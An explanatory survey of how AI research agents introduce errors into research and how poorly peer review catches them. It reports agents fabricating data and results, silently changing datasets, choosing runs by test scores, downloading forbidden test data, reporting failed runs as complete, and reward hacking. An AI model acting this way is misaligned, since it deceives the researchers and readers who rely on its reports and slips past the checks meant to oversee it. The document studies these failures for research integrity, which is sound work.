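# Errors that AI systems introduce into research, and whether human review catches them

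## What counts as an error and how detection is measured

In much scientific research, a scientist now writes programs, runs them on data and reports the results. Since 2024, AI systems have taken over growing parts of this work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop sometimes runs for days. A research agent is an agent that carries out research tasks.

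Some of what research agents produce is wrong. The traditional safeguard is peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. How well it works on AI-generated research depends on the kind of error, which parts of the work reviewers examine, and how one counts the errors they miss.

### One study, stage by stage

In a hypothetical machine learning study, researchers want to know whether adding computer-generated photographs of leaves to real ones helps a program recognise plant diseases.

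| Stage | What happens in the leaf study | What a reviewer of the paper sees |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The group decides what to test | A few sentences in the introduction |
| Literature | Someone searches for earlier work | A related-work section and a reference list |
| Data | Someone collects photographs and splits them into a training set and a test set | A paragraph and perhaps a table of counts |
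| Code | Someone writes the training and scoring programs | A description in words |
| Runs | The programs train the classifier, often many times | The runs that the authors chose to report |
| Analysis | Someone compares scores and draws plots | Tables and figures |
| Write-up | Someone turns the results into claims | All of it |

Agents can now do everything in the middle column. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas and drops those too close to existing papers. It then writes and runs the experiment code, takes notes after each experiment, plots the results and fills in a blank conference paper section by section. It queries a database of papers over 20 rounds to add references. A separate automated reviewer then grades the manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues,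 2026) surveys tools for every stage of research, including responding to reviewers and publicizing the paper afterwards. It cites a cost of about $15 per paper for The AI Scientist and a run in which another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

People no longer have to choose the research question either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human communicates only with a managing agent. The research agent receives fixed messages telling it to resume, along with critique and review of its work. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written so much that the two researchers expect reviewing it to take months.

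Human reviewers mostly look at the last row of the table. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that journals and conferences mainly evaluate the final paper and only occasionally the code. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is an example. Its main-track handbook encourages authors to upload code as a separate file but does not require it (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers for its evaluations and datasets track do not have to read supplementary material (NeurIPS, 2026), and under its general guidelines, reviewers of theory papers do not have to check every line of a proof.

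Reviewers seem to examine code less than the rules allow. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked back at 74 submissions they had handled for computer-vision conferences. Sixteen included code. Of the 48 reviews of those sixteen, two mentioned the code, and both only praised the effort. They acknowledge that this is a small sample from one part of one field, but the likely reason applies more widely. Reviewers rarely have time to rebuild the software environment, rerun the experiments and inspect the methods used for comparison, according to *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026).

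People sometimes check the work before the manuscript stage. Before Yamada and colleagues sent three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, they checked that the code for each one ran and implemented the stated idea. But they had built the system themselves, and a reviewer who receives only the manuscript cannot repeat that check. Kong and colleagues warn that errors from early stages can grow in later ones, so a reviewer of the finished paper may be reading a careful account of a result that went wrong when someone split the photographs.

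### Four kinds of fault

An error, or defect, is a feature of a research output or its code that makes a stated result or claim false, unsupported or impossible to reproduce. There are four kinds of error, and some are much easier to notice than others.

**Code that crashes.** In the leaf study, the scoring program tries to read a column that the data file does not have, so it stops and prints a message naming the problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) records 85 crashes of one type in one model's runs, all caused by a function that lacked default values for its inputs. One easy repair would fix them all.

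**Some code runs but computes the wrong thing.** Suppose the leaf data contain several photographs of the same leaf, and the program puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier is then tested on leaves it was trained on, and its score comes out too high. This is data leakage, and it produces no error message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases silent errors and gives a plainer example. A data-analysis agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the program paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

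**A true result can be wrongly described.** For example, an abstract might claim that a classifier improved on crops in general when the improvement was shown only on tomato leaves. Leaving out information can also make a description wrong. Luo and colleagues found that two AI research systems sometimes ran their experiments on only part of the data provided and didn't say so in the paper. Similarly, a citation can refer to a real paper but get its details or findings wrong.

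**An invented result or source.** The paper reports five repeated runs when only one took place. In one case from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, a model claimed a "numerical verification" it had never carried out. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that made up some of the data points it was supposed to read off a published figure. Invented references are the best-known form. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them from papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and classes 66% as total fabrications rather than distortions of real sources.

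Misdescribed sources should be distinguished from invented ones, because a check for one can miss the other. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that, in a test of AI literature search with models from mid-2025, the most reliable tool invented no references, but only 78% of its references were perfect. A reviewer who only confirmed that each cited paper exists would have missed the flaws in the other 22%.

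Of the four kinds of error, only a crash is apparent without checking. The computer halts when an instruction breaks the rules of the programming language, but those rules do not cover what the scientist meant. Code that splits photographs at random runs normally even when two of them show the same leaf, and a word processor accepts false sentences. To find the other three kinds, somebody has to compare the output with something outside it, such as the question, the data, the log of what ran, or the cited paper.

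Yan and colleagues audited 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any failure. They then turned some of these silent errors into visible failures, for instance by having the software refuse a merge that lacks a pairing rule. On the same tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. An agent's closing message doesn't reliably reveal failure either. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark of complete scientific workflows in which one agent program ended three quarters of its failed runs by stating that the work was complete.

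As models improve, quiet errors may make up an even larger share of the total. In tests on quantum computing programs, *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found that weaker models mostly failed to produce code that ran, while stronger ones mainly struggled to produce code that was scientifically correct. One kind of fault can also lead to another. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, includes a program that finished without reporting an error but produced no output. When agents encountered anomalies like this, they typically accepted the output as valid, and in the worst case they fabricated results.

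### Poor judgement and sabotage

A paper can be free of errors and still be bad. If the leaf study tests an idea that nobody needs, or compares its classifier with a weak baseline and says so openly, every statement in it may be true. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites a list of six ways in which attempts at autonomous machine-learning papers failed. The list includes "implementation drift", where the code departs from the plan, which produces errors, but also "weak experimental taste", which is poor judgement.

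Peer review mixes them as well. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality, and questions about whether the claims hold up fall mainly under quality. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer found an error, and an acceptance is weak evidence that there was none. The distinction is not always clear. Luo and colleagues saw AI systems replace the measure of success the user had specified with another, seemingly at random. This is a questionable choice if the paper discloses it, but a false claim if the paper presents the new number as the one the user asked for.

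Sabotage differs from error in intent. A saboteur, human or machine, wants the result to be wrong and has reason to put the fault where reviewers do not look. The faulty line of code may be identical to an honest mistake, but a detection rate measured on honest mistakes would probably overstate how often reviewers catch sabotage. Reward hacking falls between the two. A system that reward hacks satisfies the measure used to score its work without doing the work the measure stands for. This can happen without anyone intending a false result, and a claim that rests on reward hacking is an error like any other.

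### Detection rate, escape rate and false alarms

Suppose a paper contains ten errors, and a reviewer raises eight objections, of which four point to real errors. The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. The escape rate is the share that remains after review, here 60%. The other four objections are false alarms.

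A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every error but be useless. Studies often report only the detection rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten papers and had AI systems review them. One system made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors. Litvak could not tell how many of the other comments were justified, because the original papers also contained flaws that nobody had catalogued.

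For a body of research rather than a single paper, the quantity of interest is the number of errors that survive:

escaped errors = outputs × errors per output × (1 − detection rate)

The number of errors that escape review is the number of papers, times the average number of errors per paper, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 papers contain an average of 0.5 serious errors each and reviewers detect 30% of them. The papers then contain 50 errors, of which reviewers find 15 and miss 35 (100 × 0.5 × 0.7). If errors per paper and the detection rate stay the same, the number of missed errors grows in proportion to the number of papers.

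The identity is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that authors correct whatever reviewers find. Kong and colleagues note that authors sometimes promise revisions in their replies and never make them. The meaning of "serious" must also stay fixed, because including misprints would raise the number of errors per paper many times over.

The detection rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on the reviewer. If 20 of the 50 errors are visible in the text, where reviewers catch 60%, and 30 are in the code, where they catch 10%, they find 12 and 3, which gives the 30% above. If the mix changes to 10 in the text and 40 in the code, the same reviewers find 6 and 4 at the same catch rates. Their detection rate drops to 20%, and they miss 40 errors.

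### Three ways to measure detection

Detection is hard to measure because calculating the share of errors a reviewer found requires knowing how many errors there were.

**Planted errors** solve this. An experimenter inserts known errors into a paper and counts how many a reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They made four copies of each paper, one clean and three with up to four errors each, so that no copy had an implausible number of mistakes. The 357 errors ranged from subtle (a sign flipped in a minor term of an equation) to blatant (a cited conclusion reversed). They used the clean copies to count false alarms.

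Planted errors may be unlike natural ones, as both Zubeldia and colleagues and Litvak concede. The score also depends on how hard the experimenter makes the errors to find. Litvak's first batch was so basic that the AI systems found practically everything, and he reached a harder set partly by deleting necessary information from the papers instead of inserting mistakes. Even if each planted error were realistic, the mix of errors might not be, and the arithmetic above shows how the mix affects a detection rate. Both experiments also altered only the text of papers. Tests of this design reveal little about faults in the code, because a fault such as a leak between training and test photographs can leave the text perfectly consistent with itself.

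**Errors found later** are natural by definition. Researchers count the corrections, retractions and failed replications of papers that passed review. Errors that nobody finds are never counted, so this method overstates the share that reviewers catch. In the base example, suppose readers later discover 5 of the 35 escaped errors. Review then appears to have caught 15 of 20 known errors, or 75%, when the true figure is 30%.

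No one knows how many errors go undetected. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a retraction rate of 0.05% for papers in AI and a survey of about 1,600 scientists from various fields, in which more than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. Neither figure is an error rate, because a retraction requires somebody to notice a problem and act, and a reproduction can fail because the paper left out a detail. A more recent approach is to run an AI checker over published papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for 2,500 papers, and the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. This method finds errors that no reader had reported, but its count includes the checker's false alarms and leaves out the errors the checker missed.

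**Repeat review by experts** means having a second set of qualified people review the same work and comparing the errors each set finds. This can sometimes yield an estimate of the total number of errors. If one expert finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, then the first expert caught half of what the second one found. If the first expert also caught half of all the errors, there are about 20. The calculation assumes that the two experts miss errors independently. If both overlook the same hard errors, or neither opens the code, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

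Experts also disagree in their judgments, not only in which errors they notice. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. Yamada and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 0.66 from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment on the consistency of human decisions to accept or reject papers; random decisions would score about 0.50. Both findings concern judgments of whole papers, which depend partly on taste, and experts may well agree more about whether a particular equation is wrong. But someone still has to decide the disputed cases, and those decisions affect the measured detection rate.

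Litvak considers combining the methods by weighting results on planted errors according to how often each type occurs in real papers, estimating those frequencies from what the best reviewers find. He concludes that this probably would not work yet, because it fails for any type of error that no reviewer catches. His own test included seven errors that no system caught, and he had created all seven by removing something from a paper.

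## How AI agents introduce errors at each stage of research

Research agents sometimes leave things out of their papers, and the only way to find these omissions is to look at the run.

Luo and colleagues did this for two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a research problem so that no language model could have seen it in its training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, test it and write a paper. Because Luo and colleagues made the data themselves, they could change one feature of the task at a time and knew the highest score a system could legitimately reach.

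Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) also reported problems with a system they built. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, they describe an agent that starts, as a new student might, with one published paper and its code, and tries to improve on the method. They checked its manuscripts against the code and results. They consider Luo and colleagues' tests limited because the two systems tested predate modern coding agents. This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but it is weaker for errors that come from how a system is put together, because a better language model in the same arrangement would still receive the same information.

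### Ideas and earlier work

Jr. AI Scientist gives the text of a published paper to a language model, which lists the paper's weaknesses and proposes ways to fix them. The system then searches a database for similar work and revises any idea that looks too close to an existing one. This search can easily miss a match if an older field uses a different name for the same technique. The finished paper then confidently claims novelty and leaves the older work out of its related-work section, and only someone who knows that work would notice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation in which the original AI Scientist classed established techniques as novel.

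Jr. AI Scientist builds its reference list starting from the reference file of the paper it is extending, because database searches alone often returned too few references. This probably leads to fewer invented references, but it can't ensure that a real source supports the sentence that cites it. Miyai and colleagues still list improper citation among the system's risks.

### Choosing a benchmark

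A benchmark is a standard dataset with an agreed method of scoring. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 benchmarks, ranging from very easy to very hard, and told it to choose four. They gave the benchmarks random names and shuffled the list for every run. They also showed the best previous score next to each name. Easier benchmarks had higher scores, so a system could infer how hard each one was.

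Difficulty did not affect which benchmarks Agent Laboratory chose. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection. The share was 79.6% when Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks only when it could see the scores. The easiest of five tiers accounted for 47.1% of its selections with scores and 18.0% without them, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

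Every number in the resulting paper could be correct. The error is the claim that the method works on the problem in general, based on only four easy datasets. In an established field, a specialist would know which benchmarks were missing, so reviewers are more likely to catch this error than most of the others in this section. They would not have this advantage with a new problem, where they would know of only the four benchmarks in the paper.

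### Preparing the data

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. Even a method that had found the true rule would disagree with every flipped label, so it could score at most about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would mean either that the method had learned the flipped labels or that the system had tested it on different data.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, but both sometimes changed the data. In one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the score was 71%, above the limit of 70%, and the code showed that the system had used only part of the dataset. In another, the system generated its own dataset. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five of its 20 runs. Three of those five scored 100%, although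 at least a fifth of the labels in the test set the system had been given were wrong.

Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose it too. An alert reviewer might question a perfect score, but would have little reason to question the 66% that Agent Laboratory reported on its invented dataset, because it looks like an ordinary result on a hard problem.

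Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in The AI Scientist v2, which they compared with their own system in *DiscoveryAgent*. The AI Scientist v2 did not use the datasets they supplied and often built its methods on synthetic data. When they tested one of these methods on real protein measurements, it ranked 112th out of 113, and its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the measured values. The ranking is weak evidence about the system's general abilities, because it normally gathers its own data and they had adapted it to a task it was not designed for. However, a paper that reported results only on the synthetic data would not have revealed the failure.

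### Two systems that found the answers online

The protein task also produced two cases of leakage. It used ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements that record how swapping individual building blocks of a protein changes what the protein does. Researchers use the collection to compare programs that predict these effects. Queen and colleagues gave each research agent 555,501 measured variants to learn from and held back 140,810 others, taken from different positions in the same proteins. They fixed this split before the work began and kept the test data out of the agents' working folders, but an agent with internet access could still download that data from the public collection.

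In each round of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, a directing agent tests one hypothesis by asking other agents to search the web or write and run code. During a fully autonomous run, the system downloaded held-out ProteinGym data despite instructions not to. The leak was not obvious from the code, which used a stored set of predicted protein effects.

An audit agent traced the stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The agent is a language model that can search a run's saved logs, code and data and answer questions about them. The researchers then restored the system to its state at the end of round 5, blocked known sources of ProteinGym results and restricted access to files outside the working folder. The system continued from round 6. Later audits found no further access to test data, either in the rest of that run or in a separate run that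 a scientist steered. After the repair, the autonomous version ranked third of 113 methods and the steered version ranked second.

In the other case, Queen and colleagues ran Kosmos, an autonomous research system, on the same task through its developer's website. During the run, Kosmos retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet, so they excluded it from the protein ranking. Kosmos had been competitive on their other prediction task, classifying stars that vary in brightness, where it came second to DiscoveryAgent by a gap too small to be statistically significant.

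Queen and colleagues treated the two violations differently. They resumed DiscoveryAgent from a clean state and kept it in the ranking, but excluded Kosmos. This favours DiscoveryAgent, their own system, though it was also easier to resume because it saves its full state after every request.

If nobody had examined the records, a paper on either run could have accurately described the split between training and test data without revealing that a leak had bypassed it. The leaks could have happened without any intention to cheat, because an agent that builds a predictor has good reason to search for useful inputs, and published predictions for the same proteins look useful. An instruction to avoid test data relies on the agent to recognise the data when it finds them. Blocking a web address works even if the agent doesn't recognise the data. Readers of a paper can rarely tell which safeguard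 the researchers used.

### Code that measures the wrong thing

To test an idea, Jr. AI Scientist gives a coding agent the original program and a description of the change. The agent writes a new script, and the system runs it. If a result file appears, the system labels the code "non-buggy". If not, it can return the error messages to the agent for another attempt. This check filters out code that crashes, but a script that computes the wrong quantity and saves it to a file still passes.

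DiscoveryAgent made an error of this kind in a study of immune cells. In the third round, its analysis needed groups of paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. The system grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it put every gene whose name starts with CD in one family. Biologists give CD names to many cell-surface molecules, whether or not their genes are related. The code ran and produced statistics, but a later audit found that the round's conclusion was compromised.

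The phrase "paralog families" in a methods section suggests to a reader that the researchers took the groups from a standard database. To learn otherwise, the reader would have to open the code or notice odd members in a list of thousands of genes.

### Choosing a metric

A metric is the formula that turns a method's answers into a score. Luo and colleagues defined two for their puzzle, neither better than the other, and gave both to the systems. Shape-weighted accuracy counts a row with four different shapes four times as heavily as a row with one, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. They then mislabelled some test examples so that one metric would give a lower score than the other. In a trial with a simple classifier, the difference was 3 to 5 percentage points. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

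Agent Laboratory's choice of metrics depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed them. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, it used only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the mislabelling worked against it. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it used both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used both in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 runs it used neither and substituted measures such as the training loss, which a program minimises while it learns and which is a poor measure of performance on new examples.

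Arbitrary choices like these don't inflate results on average, so they are a milder fault than the leaks. But readers can't distinguish them from biased choices in the finished paper. If a paper reports only one metric, readers can't tell whether the system dropped another, or why.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Agents can repeat an experiment many times with little effort, so they need a way to choose which attempt goes into the paper. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to train on one part of the data, choose between versions using a second part (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end. In both systems that Luo and colleagues examined, the component that picks the best attempt also had access to the test scores.

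To test whether test scores influenced which attempt each system chose, the researchers took sets of five attempts and ranked the attempts in each set by performance. In the original version, the attempt with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the altered version, they reversed only the order of the test scores. A component that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

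| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems shifted towards whichever attempt had the high test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. In the journal version of the study, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues call this "functionally equivalent to automated p-hacking". P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. They also report that an AI auditor with access only to the manuscripts detected the four kinds of fault they studied barely better than chance.

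The leaf study from the previous section can show how large the effect might be. Suppose the existing classifier gets 80% of new photographs right. An agent tries 20 modifications, none of which makes any real difference, so each modified classifier also has a true accuracy of 80%. The test set contains 400 photographs. Because of chance in which photographs ended up in the test set, a measured accuracy typically differs from the true one by about 2 percentage points:

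√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

A single modified classifier has a chance of about 2.4% of scoring 84% or more. The chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 38%. On average, the best of the 20 scores about 83.7%. If the agent reports that one, the paper contains the middle column of this table:

| Classifier | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 80.0% | 80.0% |
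| Modified (best of 20) | 83.7% | 80.0% |

Anyone who reran the winning version on the same photographs would get 83.7% again, but the whole improvement is luck. If the agent had chosen the winner on separate validation photographs and then tested it once, the expected score would have been 80%.

This example exaggerates the spread of the 20 scores because it treats them as independent, whereas versions of one classifier tend to get the same photographs right. With a larger test set of 10,000 examples, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the same selection would add only about 0.7 points. But many published improvements are no bigger than that, and an agent can make far more than 20 attempts.

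Jr. AI Scientist includes a search of this kind. Once it gets an idea to run, it modifies the code up to 50 more times and moves on when a version beats the original method. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of its successes may be chance discoveries that would not carry over to other datasets. The system wrote six manuscripts for each of its three starting papers, and one of the researchers added a second round of selection by choosing the best of each six for the main evaluation. The researchers disclosed this and reported the scores of all 18, so readers can correct for it.

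Trying many versions is not an error in itself. An astronomer had DiscoveryAgent train 190 model configurations to estimate galaxy distances. The researchers then retrained selected models and scored them on a separately constructed sample. About 27% of the test galaxies in that sample had also appeared in the original development data, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

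### Numbers that no run produced

After the experiments, a writing agent drafts the paper from the results. Jr. AI Scientist gives its writing agent the code, summaries of the results and the source text of the original paper. At this stage, the agent can make simple errors, such as miscopying a number. Transcription errors fell significantly after the developers began converting one set of results into finished tables automatically.

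In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one component of a method at a time to learn how much it contributes. Most machine learning papers include a table of these results, and language models are trained on many such tables. If a result is missing, a model can produce a plausible row of numbers without anyone having run the experiment, because it generates text that fits the surrounding document.

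An independent evaluation of the original AI Scientist, cited by Liu and colleagues, found wrong or invented numerical results in four of the seven completed manuscripts. Miyai and colleagues also found invented numbers and claims in some of Jr. AI Scientist's papers, and they list the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions among its risks. An invented table row has the same format and number of decimal places as a real one. A reviewer could catch it if it contradicted another part of the paper. Otherwise, someone has to search the research record for the run that should have produced it.

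### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

AI agents can overstate their results even when every number they report is correct. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a test of research agents on four machine learning ideas, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. Its list of recurring problems includes "overexcitement", in which agents declared success despite obvious failures.

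DiscoveryAgent's study of immune cells contains a subtler error. The system identified a class of "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and also influence many, and found that they were highly enriched for proteins that drugs can target. But well-studied genes have more database entries of every kind, and the original analysis had not adjusted for this. When the researchers repeated it with an audit agent and adjusted for how thoroughly each gene was documented, the pattern weakened, and only the association with small-molecule drugs held up.

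A biologist reviewing the paper might well have asked about this, because the alternative explanation is familiar and the paper includes the reasoning. A reviewer would find it harder to detect that the system often ran many statistical tests and emphasised the results that passed strict thresholds, instead of presenting the work as exploratory. If the paper omits the number of tests, a reader cannot judge how surprising those results are.

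### Why training produces overclaiming and reward hacking

Some of these errors come from the design of the system around the language model, such as a selection component that has access to test scores. Others probably come from how developers train the model.

Part of that training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a substitute for what the developer wants, such as the number of automatic tests that code passes or the rating a grader gives a report. If the model finds a way to raise the score without doing the work, training reinforces that too, which is called reward hacking. For example, a program that returns the expected test answers without solving the general problem can get the same score as a correct one.

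Overclaiming can arise in the same way. Suppose a model has failed at a task and can either admit it, for a score of 0, or claim success. The claim earns 1 if the grader believes it and loses a penalty c if the grader does not. If the grader believes a share q of false claims, the average score for a false claim is:

q − (1 − q) × c

This is above zero whenever c is less than q / (1 − q). If the grader accepts one false claim in five, a penalty of 0.25 removes the advantage. If it accepts half of them, the penalty must equal the reward for success. With no penalty, false claims always have an advantage. The incentive is therefore strongest when claims are hard to check, as with most of the errors described above.

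Experiments on finished research agents are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Luo and colleagues blame The AI Scientist v2's changes to its data on internal feedback that seemed to favour quick routes to a high score. But that feedback operates while the system runs, and their tests can't separate its effect from that of the model's earlier training. Instructions can also create pressure. Liu and colleagues cite a benchmark that puts research agents in dilemmas about research integrity, where 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. That figure combines different outcomes in situations designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary research.

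Jr. AI Scientist offers more direct evidence that a grader can favour the wrong paper. Its writing agent revises each draft in response to comments from AI reviewers, such as complaints about missing details. Miyai and colleagues then had a different AI reviewer score the finished manuscripts. For one of the three starting papers, the manuscript they selected scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. They found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring manuscripts. The comparison covers only a few papers and the scores are close, but using these scores as a training reward would, in this case, have reinforced the manuscripts with more fabrication.

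## How often AI-generated research is wrong

Nobody has measured an error rate for AI-generated research as a whole. Several groups have checked the output of particular systems on particular tasks, before any journal or conference reviewed it. Some groups counted faulty papers, while others counted false statements or failed runs, so their percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what each is a percentage of.

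### Seven papers by The AI Scientist

The figure of four faulty manuscripts in seven comes from *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025). They ran the original version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They gave it a working program that predicts how people will rate films and asked it for ways to reduce the energy such programs use. They also supplied two ideas. The system added ten of its own and tried to implement all twelve.

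Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system could not fix coding errors. The other seven each led to a manuscript, but four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and scores. So at most three of the twelve ideas led to a paper with correct numbers.

Besides reporting wrong numbers, the system ran flawed experiments and made poorly supported claims. One experiment tested a variant of cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part in turn. The "e-fold" variant saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e. The system planned to compare four values of e but left it at 2 throughout, and it didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The variant appeared to beat the standard method, a result that Beel and colleagues describe as impossible by design. In another manuscript, the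 system claimed that an algorithm was energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. It didn't discuss whether the one-second difference was more than chance, or why the algorithm used more memory.

The researchers judged the manuscripts themselves and could compare the text with the code. But the sample is tiny. Even if the seven manuscripts were independent, four in seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%. They were not independent, because all seven came from one program and one dataset, a limitation that Beel and colleagues acknowledge.

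### Kosmos, one statement at a time

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) counts faulty statements rather than faulty papers, so a paper with twenty wrong numbers counts for more than a paper with one. The Kosmos system is the one that later retrieved the protein benchmark's answers from the internet. Given a dataset and a broad objective, it runs for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a publication.

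The developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
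| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues give only the total and the percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit them. They think interpretations were the least often accurate because Kosmos tends to conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The experts also noticed that it made excessively strong claims. With only 19 interpretations, the true share that are accurate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

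An average Kosmos report has three or four sections, each describing one discovery with about 25 claims. If 79% of claims are accurate, each section contains about five wrong claims and each report 15 to 20. Probably almost every report contains at least one error.

The method could overstate or understate the error rate. The experts marked a statement as refuted when their own analysis gave a different result, but two competent analysts can differ without either being wrong. When an expert was unsure, the developers could clarify the statement before asking for a final verdict, so some badly worded statements were judged in a clearer form. The developers also chose the three reports, which they call representative.

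### Tasks with no honest solution

The best-known percentage comes from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), a set of 33 research tasks that each contain a hidden obstacle, such as a data file that has column headings but no data. The only correct response is to stop and report the problem. Seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs. The researchers then assessed each report and the record of the run, using a checklist they had written in advance.

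They found explicit misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. In another 43 they found no misconduct, but the work was incomplete or methodologically unsound. Together, these runs make up the 34.2% mentioned earlier. In one of the misconduct runs, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received an empty file that was supposed to contain machine sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average temperatures and vibration levels, and issued a maintenance schedule.

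This is no base rate for ordinary research, where most tasks can be completed. If a share t of ordinary tasks contained an obstacle like these, and agents behaved as they did in the benchmark, such obstacles would spoil this share of all tasks:

t × 0.342

The result is 1.7% if one task in twenty has an obstacle and 17% if half do. The benchmark does not include an estimate of t, the share of tasks with an obstacle. Errors on tasks without an obstacle would add to these figures.

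The 34.2% also depends on which obstacles the researchers included. They used 11 kinds, with three tasks each. Problems occurred in 95% of runs when a required tool was unavailable and in 81% when data were missing. Leaving out these two kinds would lower the overall figure to 22%. No run had a problem on the tasks that gave agents a reason to look at the test set or to report only favourable metrics, though zero cases in 21 runs of each kind is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Yang and colleagues tested models in a simple loop, without a separate component that chooses among finished attempts. Their result therefore fits the earlier evidence that much of the selection on test scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment came from how the two systems were built.

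The agents' instructions also mattered. In the main test, they forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data tasks three times with these instructions and three times without them.

| Missing-data tasks | With pressure to finish | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the report with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
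| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, agents invented data just as often but nearly always admitted it, which helps a reviewer a great deal. The rate of hidden fabrication in the main test is therefore probably higher than a researcher would get with milder instructions. Yang and colleagues also note that they did the annotation themselves and did not measure how often annotators agreed.

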